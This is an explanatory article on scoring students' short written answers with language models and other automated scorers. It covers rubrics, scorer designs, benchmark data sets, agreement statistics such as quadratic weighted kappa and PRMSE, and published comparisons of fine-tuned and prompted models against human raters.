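# Automated scoring of students' short written answers with large language models: agreement with human graders and the cost of interpretability

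## Short written answers and the systems that score them

Automated short-answer scoring is the use of software to score the brief answers that students write in tests and classroom exercises. Testing specialists call such an answer a constructed response, because the student has to produce it instead of choosing it from a list. The term can also cover essays, speech and performances, but research on short answers uses it more narrowly. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) describes answers of one to five sentences, scored on correct content and the reasoning the student shows. An item is one question together with its scoring rules.

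Most research on this software measures how closely its scores agree with those of trained people. As the models have grown larger, it has become more important to know how much of that agreement must be given up so that a person can follow how the software arrived at a score.

Open questions let students show complex skills, according to *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a manual from the US testing organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS). They also take work to mark, because few answers are plainly right or wrong and somebody has to judge how much knowledge each one shows. Todorov, Klunder and Belloni (2025), in *Evaluating the Potential of LLMs for Better Short Answer Scoring*, observe that this work pushes teachers towards multiple-choice questions, which are quick to mark but often measure knowledge only superficially.

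Short answers also differ from essays in that raters score them for content, not writing quality, as Higgins, Brew and colleagues (2014) point out in *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?* The student has to supply, for example, a scientific principle or a detail from a reading passage. Software can score essays fairly well from grammar, vocabulary and length, but for a short answer it has to determine whether the answer contains a particular idea, however the student worded or spelled it.

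### How people score a short answer

Take an invented science item. On a warm day, drops of water form on the outside of a glass of ice water, and the student must explain where the water comes from and why it collects on the glass. The rubric, which is the set of written rules for awarding each score, runs from 0 to 2:

- 2 points: the answer states that the water comes from vapour in the air, and that the vapour turns to liquid when the cold glass cools it.
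- 1 point: the answer states one of these ideas.
- 0 points: the answer states neither.

A student writes: "The water is from the air. It gets on the glass because the glass is cold." The answer comes close enough to the first idea but gives only half of the second, since it names the cold as the cause but never mentions a change from gas to liquid. One reader might give it 2 points and another 1, and the rubric alone does not determine which score is right.

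Testing programmes therefore supplement the rubric with other material and checks, which the ETS manual describes. Experts choose exemplars, which are real student answers whose scores they have agreed on, including unusual ones that are hard to score. They also write notes for the particular item. For the glass of water, a note might require answers to mention a change of state, and the answer above would then earn 1 point. Raters train on this material and must pass a qualifying test before they start. During scoring, supervisors mix answers with known scores into each rater's queue and rescore some of the rater's other work.

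The raters need not be teachers. Massachusetts's contractor also hires business people and graduate students, according to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2022). Raters for grades 3 to 8 need at least 48 college credits, with two classes related to the subject. High school raters need a four-year degree and a degree in a related field.

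A second rater then independently scores some or all of the same answers. In one of the manual's invented case studies, a programme double-scores a random 5 per cent of answers; in the other, it double-scores every answer from the trial run. Poor agreement suggests that the rubric or the training needs repair, but ETS cautions that good agreement cannot confirm that raters apply the rubric as intended. Two raters who both favour long answers, for example, will agree closely with each other. The same problem affects scoring software, because developers almost always train it to predict human scores and judge it by how well it does so.

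Programmes must also decide whether raters give one overall score (holistic scoring) or separate points for separate ideas (analytic scoring). Under analytic scoring, the student above gets a point for the source of the water but none for the change of state. The total is still 1, but a teacher can see what is missing. The *concept-based* rubrics in *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis* (2025) similarly list the components that a correct answer needs.

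Many items fall between the two methods. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) reproduces the rubric of a reading item that asks for one character trait of a girl called Rose and one supporting detail from the story. Each part is worth a point, but the detail earns nothing unless the trait is acceptable. Raters record a single number from 0 to 2. A student with a well-chosen detail but no acceptable trait gets the same 0 as a student who wrote nothing relevant. Software trained on the scores alone has no direct way to distinguish these cases.

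### Four families of scorer

ETS divides automated scoring into two steps. One algorithm extracts information from the answer, and another turns that information into a score. The families of scoring systems differ in how they carry out these steps, which affects how much of the process a person can check.

The oldest design combines hand-built features with a statistical model. A feature is a stated property of an answer, such as whether it contains the phrase "from the air". Developers choose the features, and the model learns from human-scored answers how much weight to give each one. ETS's short-answer engine, c-rater, uses sequences of characters (which tolerate misspellings), sequences of words, grammatical relations, length and the presence of keywords. The answer about the glass would probably score higher for containing "air" and "cold". A design like this is transparent only if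 a person can read the features and repeat the steps to the score. Anyone can check whether an answer contains a particular three-letter sequence, but it is harder to follow how a thousand of them combine into a score of 1.

Fine-tuned encoders do not use the list of features. An encoder is a language model, such as Google's BERT, that processes the whole text at once. Developers take a model already trained on a large body of general text, replace its final layer with one that outputs a score, and train it further on human-scored answers. Todorov and colleagues explain that the new layer learns from scratch while the others only adjust. The result is usually a black-box scorer, because each score depends on millions of unnamed numbers.

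Both designs are supervised scorers, which learn from scored answers, usually for each item separately. Kim and colleagues trained theirs on roughly 1,000 to 1,450 answers per item. They fine-tuned a decoder model, Meta's Llama, in the same way, so a scorer built on a decoder can be supervised rather than prompted. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* reports that a scorer trained for one item often works poorly on others, so "every item is its own research project".

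Prompted decoders avoid that burden. A decoder, such as OpenAI's GPT models, generates text by predicting the next word. The user supplies the question, the rubric and perhaps some scored examples, and the model writes a score with no further training. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the rubric and ten randomly chosen examples for each possible score. Such a scorer can be used as soon as somebody has written the item, which is a large part of its appeal.

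Hybrid systems use the language model only to answer narrow questions about the text, such as whether the student states that the water came from the air or that vapour turned to liquid. A simple statistical model then adds up the findings, each with its own weight, and compares the total with fixed cut-offs. AnalyticScore, built by Kim and colleagues, works this way. A person can dispute any single finding and redo the sum by hand, but how the language model reached that finding is as obscure as in its other uses.

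### From essay grading to prompted models

The field goes back to 1966, when Ellis Page introduced a program called Project Essay Grade. His work showed that essay length correlates strongly with human ratings. Higgins and colleagues warn that a surface property such as essay length can predict scores well until students learn about it and adapt their writing to it. The same warning applies to short answers.

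Work on shorter answers began in the late 1980s, when researchers considered a question type for the GRE, the US graduate admissions test, that asked candidates to list possible explanations for an observed fact. Several content scorers appeared in the early 2000s, including c-rater, AutoMark and a system from Oxford and the examination board UCLES. Some relied on patterns that experts wrote by hand for each question, some measured how similar an answer was to a model answer, and some combined the two approaches. How hard an answer was to score depended largely on the question. One UK science item asked why some wildflowers have a strong scent and bright petals, and its rubric answer was "To attract insects", which a pattern can match. A Maryland item asked how cows, grasses and bacteria interact in an environment, and its raters looked for depth of knowledge.

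In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation funded the short-answer round of the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a public competition with $100,000 in prizes. Getting Smart's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $100K to Winners of Short Answer Scoring Competition* reported that the foundation wanted cheaper scoring so that states could move away from "bubble tests". The 256 teams had about nine weeks to build their scorers. The winner, Luis Tandalla, wrote search patterns for many of the key ideas in each question and fed them, along with word-based predictions, into a statistical model. His entry reached 0.747 on a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The runner-up used only features drawn from the words of the answers and reached 0.739.

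So all that manual work added less than 0.01. Higgins and colleagues, most of them at ETS, later tried features based on grammar and word order that needed no work on individual questions. These raised their own system from 0.759 to 0.768 on the answers used for the competition's public leaderboard. That gain was also small, but they argued for such features because students have a reason to learn only the relevant vocabulary if it is enough for a high score.

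Later systems used neural networks to choose the features. The first were recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. By 2019 researchers had fine-tuned BERT to score short answers, and it clearly outperformed earlier methods, though its accuracy tended to fall in a new subject area unless they trained it again. Prompted models came next. In *Performance of the Pre-Trained Large Language Model GPT-4* (2023), Kortemeyer had GPT-4 mark two sets of science answers as correct or incorrect. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.744 on one set and 0.611 on the other. The second score rose to 0.651 when Kortemeyer withheld the reference answer. Todorov and colleagues judged these results comparable to those of some older hand-built systems and worse than those of fine-tuned BERT. The results are now of historical interest, since GPT-4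 is several generations old.

### The public data sets

The field's main benchmark, ASAP-SAS, comes from the 2012 competition (SAS stands for short answer scoring). US state education departments contributed answers to ten items, all from grade 10 except item 10, which is from grade 8. The table combines counts from Higgins and colleagues with the subject areas that Kim and colleagues use.

| Item | Area | Points | Average words | Training answers | Test answers |
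|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Science | 0–3 | 47 | 1,672 | 557 |
| 2 | Science | 0–3 | 59 | 1,278 | 426 |
| 3 | Informational reading | 0–2 | 48 | 1,808 | 406 |
| 4 | Informational reading | 0–2 | 40 | 1,657 | 295 |
| 5 | Science (biology) | 0–3 | 25 | 1,795 | 598 |
| 6 | Science (biology) | 0–3 | 23 | 1,797 | 599 |
| 7 | Literature | 0–2 | 41 | 1,799 | 599 |
| 8 | Literature | 0–2 | 53 | 1,799 | 599 |
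| 9 | Informational reading | 0–2 | 50 | 1,798 | 599 |
| 10 | Science | 0–2 | 41 | 1,640 | 546 |

The tasks vary widely. One biology item asks for three processes that cells use to control what crosses the cell membrane. A reading item asks students to explain, with support from an article, how pandas and koalas are similar and how both differ from pythons. Item 7 is about Rose.

The data have some flaws. Stray spaces break up words in the answers to item 10, and a few answers seem to be cut off after their opening words. Two human raters scored each answer, but on some items they agreed so much more closely than raters in earlier studies that Higgins and colleagues wondered whether the second score was always independent of the first. The test counts in Kim and colleagues match the answers behind the 2012 public leaderboard, not the separate set that decided the prizes, for which the organisers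 had not released human scores by 2014. Recent results and the official 2012 results therefore appear to rest on different answers to the same ten questions, so comparing them can be misleading.

SciEntsBank and Beetle, the two sets that Kortemeyer used, have a different design. Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues (2013), in *SemEval-2013 Task 7*, prepared them for a contest among nine teams. Each question comes with at least one reference answer, and each student answer carries a label in place of a score:

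- correct: a complete paraphrase of the reference answer;
- partially correct but incomplete: some of the required information;
- contradictory: in conflict with the reference answer;
- irrelevant: on the subject, but without the necessary information;
- non-domain: no subject content at all, such as "I don't know".

For example, one question is how to separate salt from water. The reference answer is that the water evaporated and left the salt, and one student wrote that the water "dried up and left the salt". Many studies merge the labels into three classes or into two, correct and incorrect.

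SciEntsBank holds answers to 197 questions in 15 areas of science, from a standardised assessment in grades 3 to 6, according to Haller and colleagues' *Survey on Automated Short Answer Grading with Deep Learning* (2022). Beetle has 56 questions on basic electricity and electronics, taken from students' sessions with a tutoring program. Both have a major advantage over ASAP-SAS because they test scorers on questions absent from the training data, as well as on new answers to familiar questions. SciEntsBank also tests scorers on new areas of science. This is its largest test set, with 4,562 answers compared with 540 for familiar questions, according to Hugging Face's *SciEntsBank* data card.

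The organisers first removed questions that could not be judged without a chart or graph, and SciEntsBank questions with several unrelated correct answers. Ordinary science tests contain many questions of both kinds, so results on these sets may somewhat overstate a scorer's ability. Researchers still use the sets. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), for example, ran 17 prompted models on both in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*.

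### Classroom use and tests with consequences

How good a scorer must be depends on how the score is used. Teachers use formative assessment to guide learning in progress, so the student mostly needs to know what the answer lacks, and a teacher who notices a wrong score can correct it the next day. Summative assessment measures what a student has learned, for a grade or a proficiency level, and students or their representatives may want to examine the grounds for a score and contest it. Kim and colleagues argue that both uses call for explanations people can follow, for these different reasons.

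The ETS manual uses invented case studies to show how a test's stakes can affect the way it is scored. In a low-stakes social studies test, software alone scores the short answers after human raters have scored a trial set. In an admissions test for professional schools, each essay receives the average of a human and a machine score, and additional human raters score it if the two diverge. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues consider it increasingly likely that high-stakes tests will also use generative models, partly because these models reduce the work of building features by hand.

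## How agreement with human raters is measured

Before a testing programme relies on scoring software, it has the software and human raters score the same answers and compares the results. The simplest comparison is exact agreement, the percentage of answers that get the same score from both. Many reports add adjacent agreement, which also counts scores one point apart. Both figures are easy to explain, but they can be high even when the scorer is poor.

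Suppose two machine scorers, A and B, each score 100 answers to an item worth 0 to 2 points. In these invented tables, each row covers the answers that a human rater gave a particular score and shows how the machine scored them.

Scorer A:

| Human score | Machine: 0 | Machine: 1 | Machine: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 5 | 0 | 35 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 35 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 30 |

Scorer B:

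| Human score | Machine: 0 | Machine: 1 | Machine: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 7 | 0 | 85 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both scorers match the human rater on 80 of the 100 answers. If a difference of one point is allowed, A agrees on all 100 and B on 95. Yet B is close to worthless, because it gave 0 to all five of the best answers and correctly scored only two of the ten that earned 1 point. It reached 80 per cent by giving 0 to nearly every answer on an item where most answers deserve 0. A program that gave every answer 0 would have 85 per cent exact agreement and the same 95 per cent within one point.

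Adjacent agreement is an especially weak measure for short answers, because on a 0–2 item it counts only a 0 in place of a 2, or the reverse, as an error. Longer scales have a similar problem when most scores fall in the middle. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026), 18 open-weight language models (models that anyone can download and run) scored 1,000 school essays from 1 to 6. Adjacent agreement was between 82 and 95 per cent, largely because human raters had given 85 per cent of the essays a 2, 3 or 4. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.27 to 0.60 for the same models.

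### Quadratic weighted kappa

QWK compares the disagreements in a table with those that chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

O is the number of answers that the human scored i and the machine scored j. E is the number expected in the same cell if the two sets of scores were unrelated, which is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of answers. K is the number of possible scores, and w is the weight of each disagreement. With three possible scores, a one-point disagreement has a weight of 0.25 and a two-point disagreement a weight of 1. Exact matches have a weight of 0.

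For scorer A, the expected number of answers with a human 0 and a machine 1 is 35 × 35 / 100, or 12.25. Repeating this for every cell and adding up the disagreements gives these totals:

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| One-point disagreements observed | 20 | 15 |
| Two-point disagreements observed | 0 | 5 |
| Weighted total observed | 5 | 8.75 |
| One-point disagreements expected | 45.5 | 17.2 |
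| Two-point disagreements expected | 21 | 4.55 |
| Weighted total expected | 32.375 | 8.85 |
| QWK | 0.85 | 0.01 |

Scorer A has less than a sixth of the weighted disagreement expected by chance, while Scorer B has almost exactly the amount expected by chance. The program that always gives 0 would get a QWK of exactly 0.

### Rules for accepting a scorer

No calculation shows how high QWK must be before a programme can use a scorer. The most widely used rules come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, who wrote them for high-stakes tests in which software complements human raters. Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, give three of the limits, and the ETS manual describes the fourth:

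- QWK between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- It should be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters.
- The mean machine score should differ from the mean human score by no more than 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread).
- The same difference should also be small within each group of students, and programmes commonly set this limit at 0.10 or 0.15.

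Scorer A easily meets the first and third rules, since its mean score and the human mean are both 0.95. Scorer B fails both rules. Its mean is 0.09 and the human mean is 0.20, a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations.

The 0.70 threshold has a rough rationale. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that at a correlation of 0.70, machine scores account for about half of the variation in human scores (0.70 squared is 0.49). According to ETS, programmes often hold human raters to the same figure. Even so, Liu and colleagues call the choice of threshold "rather arbitrary". For their own low-stakes science items, they used an older scale on which 0.61 to 0.80 counts as good.

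ETS checks results against such limits, but the limits alone do not settle the decision. QWK tends to be lower on short scales, so the manual allows a somewhat lower threshold for items worth one or two points, which include many short-answer items. State programmes use much the same measures. The Texas Education Agency, for example, evaluates its scoring engine by exact agreement, QWK and the standardised difference in means.

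### What agreement between human raters can show

The second rule uses agreement between two human raters as a benchmark, since it shows how consistently people can apply the rubric. At ETS, when QWK between raters was below 0.60, the models trained on their scores were nearly always too inaccurate to use. This pattern may not hold for newer systems, as Hardy found no statistical link between how well humans agreed on an item and how well language models scored it.

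A machine can agree with a human rater more closely than two raters agree with each other. Test theory treats each rater's score as a true score plus an error, where the true score is the average that an unlimited number of raters would give the answer. Errors in either set of scores lower the agreement between them, so a machine that makes smaller errors than a second rater would agree more closely with the first. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with a maximum of 1. A machine with no error would correlate with a rater at the square root of the correlation between two raters. If two raters correlate at 0.65, the error-free machine would correlate with each of them at about 0.81.

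A machine can agree with a human rater more closely than a second rater does and still make substantial errors. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems in the presence of label noise*, using simulated scores for 10,000 answers whose true scores they knew. The raters correlated at 0.65 with each other and at 0.80 with near-perfect systems. They still correlated at 0.69 with far weaker systems, which explained only 65 per cent of the variation in true scores.

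With real scores, too, a machine can agree with human raters more than they agree with each other. On a 0–2 picture-description item in an English test for school students, Casabianca and colleagues found a QWK of 0.90 between machine and rater, while two raters correlated at 0.82. In an essay study, the West Virginia Department of Education (2018) reported that raters often agreed more with the scoring engine than with each other, but only about 58 per cent of those raters had met all three of the study's calibration standards.

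Rater quality also distorts comparisons between studies. Loukina and colleagues compared one simulated system's scores with the average of two raters' scores. The correlation was 0.69 with inconsistent raters and 0.86 with consistent ones, although the system's scores were identical. Subtracting human agreement, as the second acceptance rule does, did not solve the problem. When the researchers used this difference to rank systems tested against raters of different quality, some near-perfect systems ranked below mediocre ones.

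### Estimating agreement with the error-free score

The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) is a measure that removes the raters' error from the comparison. Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between the machine's scores and a target. Here the target is the true score:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against the true score) / (variance of the true scores)

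A PRMSE of 1 means that the machine predicts true scores perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than giving every answer the average score. Nobody can observe a true score, but if two raters score some of the same answers, researchers can use their disagreements to estimate the error in human scores and subtract it.

Scorer A's 20 one-point disagreements in 100 answers give a mean squared error of 0.20 against the rater's scores, which have a variance of about 0.65. Suppose a second rater's scores correlate with the first's at 0.80. Then 80 per cent of the variance, or 0.52, is variance in the true scores, and the other 0.13 is rater error. Scorer A's mean squared error against the true scores is 0.20 − 0.13 = 0.07, and PRMSE is 1 − 0.07/0.52, or about 0.86. If the raters had correlated at 0.90, QWK would still be 0.85, but PRMSE would be only about 0.77, because less of the disagreement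 could be attributed to rater error.

In the simulations, PRMSE for a single system stayed close to the correct value of 0.80, ranging from 0.76 to 0.82 whatever the quality of the raters. A comparable measure without the correction ranged from 0.43 to 0.71. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 answers with two human scores each, though 500 might be enough when raters correlate above 0.65. With only 100 double-scored answers and inconsistent raters, some estimates were around 1.6, above the measure's maximum possible value of 1.

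The correction also assumes that rater errors are random and unrelated to the answer. The simulated raters met that condition by design, but real raters may not. Any preference that all the raters share, such as one for long answers, becomes part of the "true" score and raises the measured agreement of a machine with the same bias. The true score is therefore the average score raters would give, which may differ from the score the rubric was meant to produce.

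PRMSE matters most for comparisons across items or studies. It does not change the ranking of scorers tested against the same human scores, as on a shared benchmark like ASAP-SAS.

Practical limits for PRMSE are still tentative. ETS suggests a minimum of 0.70, and 0.95 for scores that can replace human ratings directly. Casabianca and colleagues tested how lower values would affect students by adding noise to the machine scores on the picture item, which originally had a PRMSE of 0.99. When PRMSE fell to 0.70, QWK was still 0.74, so the item would have passed the usual QWK rule. They then recalculated which of four performance levels each student would reach. With PRMSE down to 0.46, about 97 per cent of students kept the level that human scoring gave them when the item carried 5 per cent of the available points, but only 90 per cent did on a shorter test where it carried 9 per cent. An amount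 of scoring error that is tolerable on one test can therefore be harmful on another. The experiment covered only one item, however. The researchers also mention an item with a QWK of 0.86 and a PRMSE of just 0.25, which is a reason not to rely on either measure alone.

### Criticisms of QWK and proposed remedies

QWK depends on how the scores are distributed, as well as on how often the scorers disagree. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023), in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, give the example of two raters who award a 9 to nearly all of 1,000 essays. They disagree on only four, yet QWK is 0.49. Critics call this the kappa paradox. The low value makes some sense, because almost identical scores offer little evidence that either rater can tell a good essay from a poor one. But QWK can therefore be low on a very easy or very hard item even when few students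 receive a wrong score.

QWK's behavior is harder to defend in another of their examples, an invented table with four possible scores. They swapped two of the counts of exact matches, so that most matches fell at one end of the scale instead of in the middle. QWK rose from 0.60 to 0.86, although the number of correct scores and the disagreements stayed the same. A rule requiring a QWK of 0.70 could therefore reject a scorer for one group of students and accept it for another, even if its error rate were the same for both.

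QWK also depends on the choice of score scale. For one essay question, Doewes and colleagues trained the same type of model on the higher of two raters' scores and then on their sum. QWK was 0.68 with the higher score and 0.70 with the sum, so the model would be rejected in the first case and accepted in the second. They found that such choices affected the result much less with linear weights, which count a two-point error as twice as serious as a one-point error instead of four times. Linear weights would need a new acceptance threshold, though, because they give different values for the same scores. Scorer A gets 0.85 with quadratic weights, 0.77 with linear weights and 0.70 when all disagreements count equally.

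Changing kappa's weights does not show where the errors fall. Rangel and Davalos point out that a model that scores every essay one point too high can have a similar QWK to one that pulls all scores towards the middle, although subtracting a point would correct only the first. They found that every open-weight model they tested pulled scores towards the middle. Essays that raters scored 6 received 4.0 on average, and essays scored 1 received 2.15. Comparing mean scores can also fail to reveal this, since one of the models had an average error of only −0.01 points. Doewes and colleagues therefore recommend examining the full table of human scores against machine scores, which would also show whether errors cluster on partly correct answers.

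Even the full table does not show which students the errors affect. Suppose half of scorer A's answers came from students still learning English. If the ten answers A scored too low all came from English learners and the ten it scored too high all came from other students, QWK would still be 0.85 and the overall means would still match. But A would score the English learners an average of 0.2 points below their human scores and the other students 0.2 points above theirs. Each gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, well over the limit for student groups.

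*Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) examines notable differences between machine and human mean scores for certain demographic groups on GRE essays. ETS recommends comparing the means for each group and reporting the uncertainty, because groups are often small. It also describes a newer check of whether students from different groups get the same machine score when their answers have the same true score. Both checks use human ratings as the standard, so neither can detect a bias that the machine shares with the raters.

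### Reliability and validity

Agreement statistics mainly measure reliability, which is how consistent scores are across raters or occasions. Validity is whether the evidence supports what people conclude from a score, such as that a student understands condensation. A scorer can be reliable without being valid. The Center for Assessment (2026) holds that scorers in official tests must be deterministic, meaning that the same answer always gets the same score. A program that scores answers by counting words meets that requirement, but its scores don't show whether a student understands condensation.

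Scoring essays by word count can produce high agreement with raters, even though word count is not an acceptable measure of how well a student argues. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to set cut-offs for essay length, then scored the remaining essays by length alone. This method reached a QWK of 0.69, just short of the usual threshold and higher than any of the 18 open-weight models. The best proprietary model reached 0.75 on a sample of 50 essays.

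Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, draw on a long tradition in testing that treats validity as an argument. The argument needs evidence for each step from a student's answer to a claim about what the score means. Agreement with experts is one piece of that evidence. A scorer weakens the argument if it gives different results for different groups or changes its scores when somebody rewords its instructions.

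A scorer can agree closely with human raters and still have either of two common faults. In construct underrepresentation, the score leaves out part of what the test should measure. A scorer for the item about water on a cold glass would have this fault if it looked for "air" and "cold" but never checked whether the student described vapour turning to liquid. In construct-irrelevant variance, the score depends on something the test should not measure, such as spelling or length in a science answer.

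Agreement with human raters is only one of five kinds of evidence in the framework of Williamson and colleagues. The others are how well the automated scorer's abilities fit the test's purpose, how its scores relate to independent measures, how it performs across different tasks and test forms, and what consequences it has for students, including particular groups.

The way a model works can also support its scores. According to the ETS manual, this support is stronger when people can see that the model's features relate to the skill being tested and have sensible weights. ETS considers it weaker for complex models such as deep neural networks, so their agreement with human raters matters more. A transparent model may therefore need less agreement to justify its use.

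The manual applies this reasoning in its invented case studies. A PRMSE of 0.75 is sufficient for the high-stakes admissions essays, which are scored by a model whose features and weights can be inspected. The low-stakes social studies test, scored by a complex model that works from word sequences, requires 0.80 on a closely related measure. Transparency is only part of the reason for the difference, since each admissions essay also receives a human score. The manual does not specify how much lower a transparent model's agreement could be.

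## Benchmark experiments: trained and prompted models against human raters

The loss in agreement from using a transparent scorer depends on how closely the best black-box scorers agree with human raters on the same items. Most experiments that measure this agreement test either supervised or prompted scorers.

### Training a scorer for one item

Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune an encoder such as BERT for the item about water on a cold glass, and has about 2,000 answers that raters have scored 0, 1 or 2. The developer first divides the answers into training, validation and test sets. The model learns from the training set, the developer uses the validation set to decide when to stop training, and the test set stays unused until the end. For item 1 of ASAP-SAS, Kim and colleagues had 1,341 training, 331 validation and 557 test answers.

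Training then follows these steps:

1. The model reads a small batch of training answers, and its new output layer gives each possible score a probability. For one answer, these might be 0.2 for a score of 0, 0.5 for a score of 1 and 0.3 for a score of 2.
2. A formula called a loss function measures how far the probabilities are from the human score. Todorov and colleagues used cross-entropy, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the human score. If the rater gave 1 point, the loss is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. With a probability of 0.8 it would have been 0.22.
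3. The training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss, then moves on to the next batch.
4. At regular intervals, the program measures the loss on the validation answers. Once the model starts to memorise individual training answers, this loss stops improving. The program then ends the training and keeps the version with the lowest validation loss.
5. The finished model scores the test answers, and the developer calculates its agreement with the human scores.

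Cross-entropy does not depend on the distance between scores. If the rater gave 2 points and the model gave that score a probability of 0.4, the loss is the same whether the other 0.6 went to a score of 1 or a score of 0. QWK penalizes a two-point error four times as heavily as a one-point error, so training with cross-entropy does not directly optimize the measure researchers usually report.

Adjusting every number in a large decoder takes a lot of computing power. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion numbers, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves each of the model's large tables of numbers unchanged and trains two narrow tables whose product is added to it. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, two narrow tables of width 16 contain 128,000 numbers in total, compared with 16 million in the original. Training fewer numbers can reduce accuracy.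 Todorov and colleagues tried several ways of fine-tuning BERT on ASAP-SAS, and adjusting the whole model worked best.

### Setting up a prompted scorer

Most of the work in building a prompted scorer is writing the instructions. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) describes a typical prompt for scoring biology answers. It gives the model a role and a task, explains how to score each category in the rubric, and then shows scored examples, half positive and half negative. Ten examples worked better than fewer.

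The prompt can end with the new answer and an instruction to finish the reply with a single number, so that a program can extract the score. Researchers call this few-shot prompting if the prompt includes examples and zero-shot prompting if it doesn't.

The developer also sets the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. At zero, the model picks the most probable word each time. Kim and colleagues set GPT-4.1's temperature to 0.7 and drew a new random set of examples for every answer, so the same answer could get a different score if it were graded again.

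A prompted scorer still needs human-scored answers, because without them nobody can check how well it works, but a few hundred may be enough.

### Agreement on the ten ASAP-SAS items

Kim and colleagues compared trained and prompted scorers on the same test answers. The table shows QWK for human raters, for GPT-4.1 with the rubric and ten examples per score level, and for four fine-tuned models. DeBERTa is a later encoder that builds on BERT. One of the two Llama scorers received the rubric with each answer.

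| Item | Human raters | GPT-4.1, prompted | BERT | DeBERTa | Llama | Llama with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (science) | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 2 (science) | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 5 (science) | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 6 (science) | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 10 (science) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
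| 3 (informational) | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 4 (informational) | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 9 (informational) | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 7 (literature) | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 8 (literature) | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| **All ten** | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| **Science** | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
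| **Informational reading** | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| **Literature** | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

GPT-4.1 ranked below all four fine-tuned models on every item. The order of the fine-tuned models is much less certain, because their averages differ by at most 0.03 and the best one varies by item. BERT, a 2018 model that is very small by current standards, came within 0.03 of the best Llama scorer.

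The gap between the best fine-tuned model and the human raters was 0.11 in science, 0.03 in informational reading and 0.22 in literature. The gap was small in informational reading because the raters agreed less with each other there. The models' scores were also lower there than in science. On items 4 and 9, the best fine-tuned models matched or slightly exceeded the raters' agreement with each other.

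Llama with the rubric meets both of Williamson and colleagues' conditions for QWK (at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below human agreement) on items 1, 4, 5, 9 and 10. GPT-4.1 meets both only on item 9. These results depend heavily on the human agreement figures, which Kim and colleagues took from a 2015 article by Mark Shermis instead of calculating them. Higgins and colleagues suspected that some second raters could see the first score. If so, human agreement is too high on the affected items, which makes the second condition too strict.

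GPT-4.1 scored low partly because of the set-up. Each prompt gave it 30 or 40 scored examples, whereas the fine-tuned models were trained on more than 1,000 answers per item. The temperature setting and the changing examples added random variation, which tends to lower agreement. Kim and colleagues included prompting as a baseline for their own transparent scorer, and a prompt refined for each item might have done better.

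Training does not guarantee a better result either. Kim and colleagues also ran two older supervised systems, and both scored below GPT-4.1. AutoSAS, which feeds hand-built features into a large collection of decision trees, averaged 0.56, and AsRRN, a neural network, averaged 0.59. Yet Higgins and colleagues had reached 0.768 in 2014 with features based on words and grammar, apparently on the same test answers. The two teams may have averaged the ten items differently, but the best fine-tuned language model was at most slightly ahead of a feature-based system more than a decade older.

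### Training a model to use the rubric

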